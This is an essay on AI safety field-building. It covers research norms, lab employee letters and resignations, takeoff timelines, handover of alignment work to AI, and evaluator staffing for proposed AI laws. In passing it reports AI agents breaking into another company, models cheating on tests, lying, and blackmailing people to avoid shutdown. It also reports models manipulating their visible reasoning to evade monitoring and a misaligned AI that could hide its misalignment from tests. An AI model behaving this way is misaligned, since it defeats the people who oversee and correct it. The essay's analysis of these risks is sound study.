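Defenders of a broad field can reply that it supplies people and methods even when its papers do little directly to reduce catastrophic risk. Someone who has spent two years breaking chatbots knows how to design an attack and can tell when a defence has only moved a weakness elsewhere. If researchers switched one in twenty of their safety papers to scheming, control or dangerous capabilities, they would produce about 64 papers a year on these topics at the 2025 rate. That is more than twice what the ten conferences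 accepted on those topics and biological risk in six years. This benefit depends on researchers actually changing topics. A funder who counts all 1,282 of the 2025 safety papers as progress on catastrophic risk will wrongly think that they already have.

Dilution is a more serious problem for norms. If reviewers demand evidence of safety and accept a preference benchmark as proof, authors can satisfy them without making anything safer. Ren and colleagues propose that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. This resembles the successful question about pay, because authors can calculate the correlation after finishing their experiments and reviewers can see at once whether it is missing. The rule would need to set a minimum number of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety measures when they had tested seven models, but it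 vanished when they had tested 18.

### How soon a change of norms pays off

The NeurIPS case suggests that some kinds of change take much longer than others. The rule took two years from proposal to adoption, and disclosure of pay more than quadrupled in the first year of the checklist. Six years after the first impact statements, when reviewers flag a paper, most authors still don't change the research itself.

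Changes in what researchers find interesting, or whom they hire, probably take about as long as building a new academic subfield, roughly a decade. Rapid growth could shorten this, because habits can change quickly in a field with many newcomers. If the number of reviewers has tripled since 2020, as the number of accepted papers has, at least two thirds of today's reviewers were not reviewing then. But most newcomers learn their habits from advisers who were already in the field.

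Under Ord's probabilities, a specific reporting rule that produces benefits within three years would keep about 90% of its value, and a change that takes ten years would keep a little under 60%. For someone who expects AI to surpass top experts before 2028, only the rule is worth attempting, and it would affect about a year of papers. A written rule may also keep more of its value if AI comes early, because developers can put a checklist question into the instructions of an AI system that writes or reviews research, whereas a professor's sense of which questions matter is much harder to pass on. The benefit of either depends on whether the companies that train the most capable models follow the norm, since they can deploy a system without a conference's approval.

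## Whether those norms reach the companies building frontier systems

The argument from norms also requires that good research practices spread to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

One reason to doubt that these norms reach the companies is that companies choose what to publish. NeurIPS could ask for an impact statement on GPT-3 only because OpenAI had submitted the paper, and a company that keeps its results private never has to satisfy a reviewer. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

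Competition is another reason the norms may not reach these companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a game where each does better by racing, although all would be better off if nobody raced. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both go slowly and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then earns a company one extra point whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

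Employees could change this by making racing less rewarding, for example by resigning, refusing some work or speaking to the press. If that lowers each company's payoff from racing by more than one point, both do better by going slowly. But if only one company has such employees, it slows down and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4. Staff norms therefore have to spread to several rival companies at once. A shared research field could help, since people from the same programmes work at all of them.

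### What people bring with them

Norms enter companies mainly through the people they hire. Long-term field-building is supposed to produce careers like that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and, according to Benton (2026) in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, had worked on these problems for almost a decade.

Some good practices have reached the companies. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw talking to METR as part of the job. A colleague, Mikita Balesni, worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Navaie, by contrast, found no outside audit in any of ten alignment papers. Some companies are ahead of academic practice on outside audits, so they probably didn't learn this practice from conferences.

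OpenAI then fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

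Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a letter in which the three say that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". They are not neutral witnesses, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employer can weaken a norm much faster than a training programme can build one, because someone who sees three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders may decide to avoid outside evaluators altogether.

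### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

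The letter is good evidence that people at different AI companies worry about the pace of AI. It is much weaker evidence that employees would make it harder for their employers to race, because signing it did not require them to oppose their employers. Amodei also signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

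Company conduct did change that month, but apparently for another reason. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced it to. Three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. That doesn't contradict the letter, which asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, but it does show that Anthropic had not slowed down even though its chief executive was among the more than one thousand people who signed.

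Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Yet Google and OpenAI were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The companies seem to have been much less receptive when employees asked for something that would lose them business.

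### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Norms matter most when they change the behaviour of people who don't work on safety, as in Coxon's case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up equity to leave, a far greater sacrifice than signing a statement.

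The reaction of people who stayed at Anthropic is at least as informative as the resignation, because it shows that staff there can say publicly that their employer is building something that might kill everyone. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Another employee, Samuel Marks, made similar statements, and the writer Cal Newport found these responses more shocking than the resignation.

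Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, but Forlini (2026) complained that it had not answered the most essential question, what people should do about the danger. In the following days the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown, which drew more public attention, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The resignation may have made those calls easier, though Amodei had already signed the July letter. A chief executive can also call for a general slowdown without slowing their own company's work. One reason for this gap between words and conduct, according to Benton, is that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust lawsuits.

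David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He says staff are so busy sprinting from launch to launch that they rarely get to consider major changes, and he concludes that the pressure for safety has to come from outside, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

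Robinson also never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. AI safety programmes mostly recruit people who know machine learning, so they are unlikely to fill this gap. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which have layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

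OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. There is little sign that Robinson's departure caused these changes. The clearest change came slightly earlier, when OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so this is better evidence that safety work inside a company can affect its decisions than any statement would be. It also suggests that staff have more influence when a company has already agreed to act on their tests than when they make moral appeals.

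### How companies change the people they hire

Companies also influence researchers. As models improve, companies need more people to work on product safety, which means making current systems refuse dangerous requests, follow instructions and resist attack. Someone who entered the field to study whether anyone could control a superhuman AI may join a company and spend years on these tasks.

This doesn't require anyone to be cynical. The work is difficult and interesting, and current models increasingly resemble the powerful systems that researchers used to speculate about, so studying their behavior seems natural. But suppose the usual approach to alignment has a deep flaw, for example because it is a mistake to aim for an AI that both pursues goals and accepts correction. Fewer people might then be looking for the flaw just as AI becomes powerful enough for it to matter.

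Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers gives a rough indication of how far this has gone. Agent foundations fell from about 18% of safety papers in 2020 to under 1% in 2025, although the number of such papers hardly changed. At these conferences, at least, theory has not grown with the rest of the field. That fits a milder version of the worry, in which companies and the subjects they care about attract nearly all the newcomers.

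Companies also affect researchers they don't employ. Many safety researchers now rely on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for their experiments and ask chatbots for advice about theory. If the agents are good at running benchmarks but bad at some conceptual work, people who do that work will look slow by comparison and may give it up. Since researchers use the same few tools, the whole field could shift the same way.

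The natural reply is that product safety should attract more people as it becomes more important. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. According to 新智元, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Connecting an alarm to an automatic shutdown might prevent a catastrophe with a more capable model, even though it sounds like routine engineering.

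The reply is persuasive for monitoring, containment and tests that can stop a launch. It is less persuasive for work whose main effect is to make a chatbot more pleasant to use, and a company can call both kinds of work "safety". It also leaves open who will study the questions that no company needs answered before its next release. Funders could reserve a substantial minority of their money for those questions without trying to keep people out of the companies.

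### The argument over leaving

In an open letter in Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He thinks their safety efforts do not slow the race enough, partly because these efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also does not expect governments to regulate the companies adequately in time.

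Part of Bengio's case is about self-deception. He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He sees a similar danger in the fatalism Coxon described among staff, who accept that the race will happen and try to make their own small part of it safe. Someone whose salary, friends and shares all depend on one company is badly placed to judge whether it should exist. Bengio has an interest here too, since he wants people to join efforts like LawZero, his non-profit for building AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but he says it lacks time and people.

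Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Another argument for staying is that a less careful person would take the job, and Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped by this thought. The argument is strong only for people whose replacements would be much worse. If a replacement would do 80% as much for safety, a researcher who stays adds only the remaining 20%, so an outside job that nobody else would fill is better if the researcher can do more than 20% as much good there.

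But Bengio is addressing many people at once, and a company could not quickly replace most of its safety staff. It would have to slow down or carry on with fewer people watching its systems. Carrying on seems more likely while rivals keep racing and no law prevents it. OpenAI paused when its own agents broke into another company, but someone had to notice and understand what they had done. A mass departure might still shock governments into acting, which could make a few dangerous months worth it. Nobody has good evidence on how likely governments are to respond that way.

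Benton chose a middle course, leaving Anthropic's safety team in August for METR. He doubts that people will find the political will to restrain AI while they can't see what happens inside the companies, and he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. At METR he can still use much of his expertise as an insider without depending on a frontier company for his salary. But METR can investigate only what companies let it see, and it needs people inside who will explain what they know, which is why the firing of Korbak matters so much. Outside evaluation needs some people who care about safety to stay at the companies as willing contacts and others to leave and become competent evaluators.

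People who leave a company can also return with more power. According to 新智元, in September a former head of OpenAI's alignment work joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and a committee with final approval over safety decisions.

Bengio's advice seems right for some staff and wrong for others. People who run the tests that can cancel a launch, or who tell outside evaluators where to look, have a good case for staying as long as the company allows it. The case is much weaker for people whose safety work mostly helps the product sell, and weaker still if that work also speeds up AI capabilities.

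### Who could act within a few years

Everyone whose conduct mattered in these events was already trained. Current staff can sign a letter, fail a model or resign this week. How long newcomers would take depends on how quickly they gain influence inside a company, which is sometimes faster than in a university. Robinson was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, and Coxon was 27, though Hubinger's standing took almost a decade of work. Someone who finishes a fellowship and joins a company at the end of 2027 could match Robinson's length of service by mid-2031, while someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 and joins afterwards would need until about 2035.

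Staff would also lose most of their influence once AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, because threats to resign matter only while a company needs its researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody slows development. Companies would still need some people to answer to regulators and the public. On this timeline, students who start now would mostly arrive too late to influence companies this way. They could do so if transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, so for them it is another hedge.

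Field-builders who want results sooner can work with people who already have jobs. They can fund posts at outside evaluators for staff who want to leave AI companies, and put researchers at rival companies in touch with one another so that no company's staff have to act alone. They can also recruit experienced engineers from aviation and nuclear power, who already have the safety knowledge that takes years to learn and would need months to learn about AI.

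## Safety and governance work after the first transformative systems

Someone who joins the field too late to influence a company's culture might still find safety work to do. The first transformative system will have successors that also need to be made safe, and other companies and countries will build similar systems, some with less care. Legislatures, courts and armies will need years to adjust to a technology that may change every few months. The deadline argument assumes that human safety research stops being useful when transformative AI arrives. If human experts stay useful during this later period, a slow project can be useful even if it produces results only after transformative AI arrives.

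David Manheim, who defends mathematical research on AI safety, made part of this case soon after OpenAI promised in 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. He argued that aligning AI of about human ability does not by itself align far smarter AI. With human-level AI, people can fall back on laws, limited deployment and human checks. Manheim thought that, on an optimistic view, these safeguards might suffice for a decade or two, but not against much stronger systems. Slow theoretical work could be ready by the time the safeguards failed.

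Jan Leike, who then led alignment science at Anthropic, gives a technical reason for the gap in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Developers align today's models partly by reading what the models write and working out what went wrong. Once models do things people can't follow, developers would have to improve a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

### Tasks that would continue

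At least six kinds of work would remain after the first transformative systems:

- Assessing each new generation. A method that worked on the last model can fail on the next. OpenAI monitors the text in which its models reason before answering, and tries not to train on that text, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions there. According to the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.
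- Investigating incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept to a rule against tricking people, Pachocki reports, while they violated the spirit of other values they had learned. Knowing why one rule held and others didn't would help developers train the next model.
- Preventing concentration of power. Someone planning a coup has always needed thousands of people to cooperate, but AI systems could replace many of them. An auditor might test whether a government's AI systems would refuse an unlawful order from the head of state.
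- Protecting public reasoning. Forethought worries about AI that tailors superhuman persuasion to each person, and about false ideologies that AI makes compelling. Researchers could put the same political questions to a popular chatbot under hundreds of invented identities and look for a consistent push towards one party.
- Verifying agreements between states. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, inspectors would have to find out whether the owners of a data centre were really serving customers or secretly training a new model.
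- Deciding what AI systems may decide. The US Congress has passed a law to keep people in the loop on nuclear weapons. Hospitals, courts and tax offices will need rules of their own, and will have to revise them as AI improves.

These tasks grow as more people get access to powerful systems. Leike thinks it would be pretty easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as capable, so a company that aligns its own model does not stop others from making a malicious one. AI can help with all six tasks, but it can also help the people who make them necessary. For example, a campaign could use AI to hide covert manipulation from an election regulator that was using AI to find it. Kokotajlo says AI systems may think a hundred times as fast as people, but people will still limit how fast society changes.

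### A takeoff of four months and one of ten years

Whether people who train now could do much of this work depends on how long takeoff lasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It focuses on software because developers can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

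Suppose that AI goes through 20 generations (an illustrative number) between human-level research ability and ability far beyond it, and that each generation needs a safety assessment. People would have about six days for each assessment if takeoff lasted four months, and six months if it lasted ten years.

| Task | What people could do in four months | What people could do in ten years |
|---|---|---|
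| Assessing new generations | Run tests they had already prepared on the first few | Develop new tests, until AI outgrows their judgement |
| Investigating incidents | Contain the damage, but seldom find the cause in time | Find causes and change how developers train the next model |
| Preventing concentration of power | Enforce existing safeguards | Pass new laws and build independent auditors |
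| Protecting public reasoning | Warn people about manipulation | Test and correct systems over several elections |
| Verifying agreements | Monitor an agreement that is already in force | Negotiate agreements and train inspectors |
| Deciding what AI may decide | Make emergency decisions | Set rules for one sector after another |

If a four-month takeoff began in autumn 2028, a three-month fellowship would take up most of it, so only people who already had the skills, a job and access to the systems could contribute much. Someone who finished a fellowship in 2027 might be working for an outside evaluator by then. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2027 would be a year into it. Governments could do little that they had not already prepared, since even SB 53, a fairly mild law, took about seven months from its first version to the governor's signature.

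If the same takeoff lasted until autumn 2038, the doctoral student would graduate four years into it, with six years left. There would be time to create an inspectorate, learn from its mistakes and train its second generation of staff.

Even so, a ten-year takeoff favours people who are ready at the start. If the value of an expert's work halves every two years as AI improves, someone who is ready when takeoff begins contributes the equivalent of about 2.8 years of full-value work over the decade, compared with 0.6 for the student who graduates four years in. If it halves every five years, the figures are 5.4 and 2.3. Legal and diplomatic work might lose value more slowly than technical research, because AI could surpass people at research long before governments let AI inspect each other's data centres.

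A slow transition to superintelligence would not necessarily keep human experts employed throughout it. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the group recommends rather than predicts. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by about 2036.

Takeoff will also probably be faster if transformative AI arrives sooner, which weakens the case for slow field-building. In Forethought's scenarios, an early takeoff is also fast. One reason is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, transformative AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. So if it arrives before a slow field-building project pays off, the people the project trains will probably have little time left to be useful.

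This limits how much continuing work can add to a project's retained share. Suppose a doctoral programme keeps 40% of its value in a ten-year takeoff and none in a four-month one. If early arrival has a one-in-four chance of leading to the slow takeoff, the retained share is 10%. As with unfinished research, keeping a tenth of the value helps most when early arrival is very likely, but even then it isn't enough to justify most doctoral programmes.

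### Can people correct alignment step by step?

Leike is optimistic partly because developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. In early 2025 he was getting nervous, when models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward) cheated on tests and lied. Most would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded by adding some training data and changing how it rewarded the model. He says this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

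Scores on broader tests also improved during 2025. In an automated audit, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a separate AI judges the result. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure, but the best available.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because he doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models are so expensive to build and have improved so smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, still fears there is too little time to learn this way.

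Learning from failure works only if people notice the failure, survive it and can fix it before the next generation of AI systems arrives. Kokotajlo doubts that they would always notice. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so earlier tests might not reveal it. Good results from weaker models are therefore limited evidence about the failures that matter most.

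A reader of Leike's essay points out that an AI writing research code makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. These judgements run through all of its routine work, so people can't check them separately. Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies of the same model would also share blind spots.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 20 generations has a 2% chance of an uncorrectable failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If better assessment halves the risk at each generation, that chance falls to about 18%. Under these assumptions, correcting alignment step by step gives experts valuable work at every generation. Garriga-Alonso would presumably put the risk per generation much lower, in which case extra experts would add less.

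The evidence since January has been mixed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, which is how correction is supposed to work, but they soon failed again. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written before the break-in, judged that alignment was improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

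Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", and he doesn't claim that the method will work indefinitely. He says automated research might leave little time to learn how to align superintelligence. So far, people have corrected many of the failures they could see in models they could mostly understand. They might continue to do so if they had six months for each generation of models, but with only six days they would have to rely on AI for most of the work.

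### Handover and obsolescence

Leike intends to rely on AI to align superintelligence. He thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If they succeed, AI systems might continue all six tasks.

The hardest objection to the argument from continuing work is that the work will go on but people will be no use at it. On this view, once AI surpasses people at every relevant task, including deciding which other systems to trust, a second opinion from a slower, less accurate human expert only causes delay. According to Lermen (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%.

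One possible reply from economics is that a less productive worker can still be useful when better ones are scarce, but AI researchers may not be scarce. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experiment design, an attempt by AI cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert. A safety organisation that hired a person would give up a lot of research that AI could have done for the same money.

An AI could surpass every human at safety research and still be a poor source of assurance about its own safety. Human experts might then be useful because they are independent of it, especially if they can use weaker AI systems that they have more reason to trust. But a sufficiently capable AI could deceive both the experts and the weaker systems.

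Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that people will have to hand over most of the work to AI systems. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he describes systems that do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a rival's misaligned AI, and make the strategic decisions. If developers do this, he thinks it is safest to start with systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. Such systems are less likely to scheme than more capable ones, and may already run more than 30 times as fast as people.

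Greenblatt thinks these first systems need only be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, and that those successors will do the same in turn. He calls the range of starting points where this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start, he puts the chance that the systems manage the remaining risks at perhaps above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals and other dangers. But he assumes developers have dealt with scheming separately, and he isn't certain the basin exists. He also says a rushed handover would be hugely risky and more time would be much better.

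In an earlier online discussion, Greenblatt argued that full handover may come before developers replace today's methods with a fundamentally different way of building AI. If so, people could use safety methods designed for current systems right up to handover, and leave later kinds of AI to their successors. He thought careful use of those methods, with many experiments, might bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to about 25%, or possibly much lower.

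Wentworth replied that a safe handover would require people to have already solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence. They would have to tell good research from "slop", which looks fine on a quick review but isn't, and make sure that an AI's more powerful descendants stay aligned.

Greenblatt asked whether the same would apply to handing over to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that aliens would get everyone killed through slop, while with humans it would depend on the details. Greenblatt thinks people could come to trust an AI's judgement by testing it in other ways, without checking whether each piece of its alignment research will hold up for later systems. Wentworth seems to think this kind of trust could work only between people, because they already have much in common.

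Wentworth is right that developers can't ignore either problem. But if each generation of AI systems can improve the next, developers may need only a partial solution before they hand over to those systems. Nobody has shown that such improvement would be reliable, so planning on Greenblatt's 90% would be unwise.

Neither view leaves much for human alignment researchers to do after handover. If Greenblatt is right, AI systems take over the research, and if Wentworth is right, people either solve the hard problems before handover or hand over to systems that may kill them. Either way, researchers have to finish their training early enough to contribute before handover. Developers who agreed with Wentworth would wait longer, which would give slow programmes more time. But according to a newsletter's *Executive summary*, even the plan in *AI 2040* ends with people handing control to AI systems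 once they are certain the systems are aligned.

### Human roles when AI is better at everything

In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that people would set direction, weigh trade-offs, apply judgement and take responsibility. They consider "deciding what is worth doing" a key long-term role for people. OpenAI had earlier aimed for fully autonomous research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. It now expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by then, alongside people.

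A company that needs public support has an obvious reason to say this. Several of the roles also depend on skills that AI may become better at. If an AI weighs the costs and benefits of a new drug more accurately than any official, superior judgement is no longer a reason to involve the official. Roles that depend on authority rather than ability are more likely to survive.

Legitimacy is one example. A parliament may write a worse budget than a committee of economists would, but it has the right to decide because citizens elected it. Greenblatt's plan keeps a similar role for people. AI systems would manage urgent risks, but people would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern Earth. The systems would also continue to accept correction from a group or institution that people ultimately run.

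Accountability is another reason for people to keep making governance decisions. Voters can remove a minister who approves a disastrous system, and a court can punish an executive who breaks the law. It is much less clear what punishing an AI would mean. But a minister who signs whatever the AI recommends, with no way to question it, isn't really accountable.

People also have a special authority over what they want. An AI might predict a voter's opinions better than any pollster, but the voter can still disagree with the prediction or change their mind. People who let an AI make the final decision about what they want would lose the chance to correct it.

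Most of this calls for ordinary citizenship, such as voting, serving on a jury or objecting to a new power station, which people can do without a safety fellowship. They do need truthful information and a way to make their decisions count, and a good AI adviser might explain the options better than a human expert.

Expertise matters more in designing the institutions through which citizens exercise this authority. Someone has to decide which group can correct the AI systems, and what the systems should do if a president and a supreme court give them conflicting orders. Citizens also need a way to tell whether the systems are following their decisions. Experts couldn't check every step of a superhuman AI's reasoning, but they could require advice from separately trained systems, publish any disagreements between those systems, and give people a right of appeal. This work needs constitutional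 lawyers, political scientists and civil servants as much as AI researchers, and a few hundred people might be enough.

People would have to do most of the governance work before handing control to AI systems, because the systems might then enforce whatever rules their developers had given them. A law student who starts in 2027 could help write those rules during a ten-year takeoff, but if takeoff began in 2028 and lasted four months, the rules would be in force before the student graduated.

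## Laws and planned slowdowns that would need more safety experts

Governments and companies can slow AI development, which gives trained people more time and lowers p, the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project produces results. Rules on AI can also make field-building more valuable without slowing development, because companies and regulators need people to do the tests and audits that the rules require.

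### What each measure asks for

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models and stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports.

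On 3 December the White House published deadlines for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Four weeks is too short to train anyone, and the accord is voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline by giving existing staff a new title and signing a contract with an evaluator it already uses, so the deadline may create few new jobs.

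Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

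Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

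| Measure | Who would do the work | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An internal team and an outside auditor at each of six companies | By 31 December 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator and independent verification organisations | After it passes | Not law; would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The same, with approval needed for each advanced model | After it passes | Not law; would require approval before release |
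| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Mostly 18 months after it passes | Discussion draft; would set safety standards that models must meet |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | After legislation | Not law |

None of the proposals in Congress is close to taking effect. Bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Massachusetts could act first. Its Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). But the House version of the bill leaves the provision out, and it will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January.

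### How many evaluators the SAFE AI Act might need

SAFE is useful for estimating the demand for experts because the government would have to find the evaluators itself. The estimate below assumes that evaluators cover four subjects at each company: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, alignment, and the safeguards around the model. It also assumes a central office that writes standards, investigates incidents and enforces the rules. All the staffing figures are guesses.

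| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Evaluators per subject at each company | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Evaluators at all companies | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| Central office | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 70 | 180 | 550 |

Money would probably not be the obstacle in the middle case. At $300,000 per person, including overheads, 180 people would cost $54 million a year. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The high case would cost $165 million a year.

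Finding the people would be harder. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 600 full-time technical workers and about 500 people in governance and other non-technical work. The field has probably grown since, but 180 evaluators would be 30% of that technical workforce, and 550 would be nearly all of it. Many of the 600 work for the companies that the government would be testing. They could move to government jobs, but they might have to sell their shares and accept much lower pay, and their old safety teams would lose them.

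More experts would be needed on top of these. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the companies need their own internal teams under the accord, and California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. Adding these demands together could overstate the number of experts needed, since several governments could rely on one good audit.

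A shortage of evaluators could also weaken a law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI must evaluate a model before its release, but the developer may release it anyway if CAISI misses a deadline. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate 12 on time. The other 18 could be released without a completed evaluation, even though the law covers all 30. Training more evaluators would make such a law more effective, which is a better argument for field-building than the number of vacancies.

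### Who could fill the posts

Governments might not have to wait for field-builders to train people. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, estimated that 403 consultancies with about 3.3 million employees in total had 1,121 qualified machine learning researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. They rated a sample of LinkedIn profiles by hand, used those ratings to test keyword filters and language models, and then estimated the number of qualified researchers at each firm.

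That is about six times the middle estimate for SAFE, but the count is uncertain. The final method correctly rejected 92.6% of unqualified people in the hand-rated sample. Without further correction, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of the 3.3 million employees, so the result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how rare such talent is. The same assumptions gave Anthropic only nine machine learning researchers, which Schons and colleagues acknowledge is implausible.

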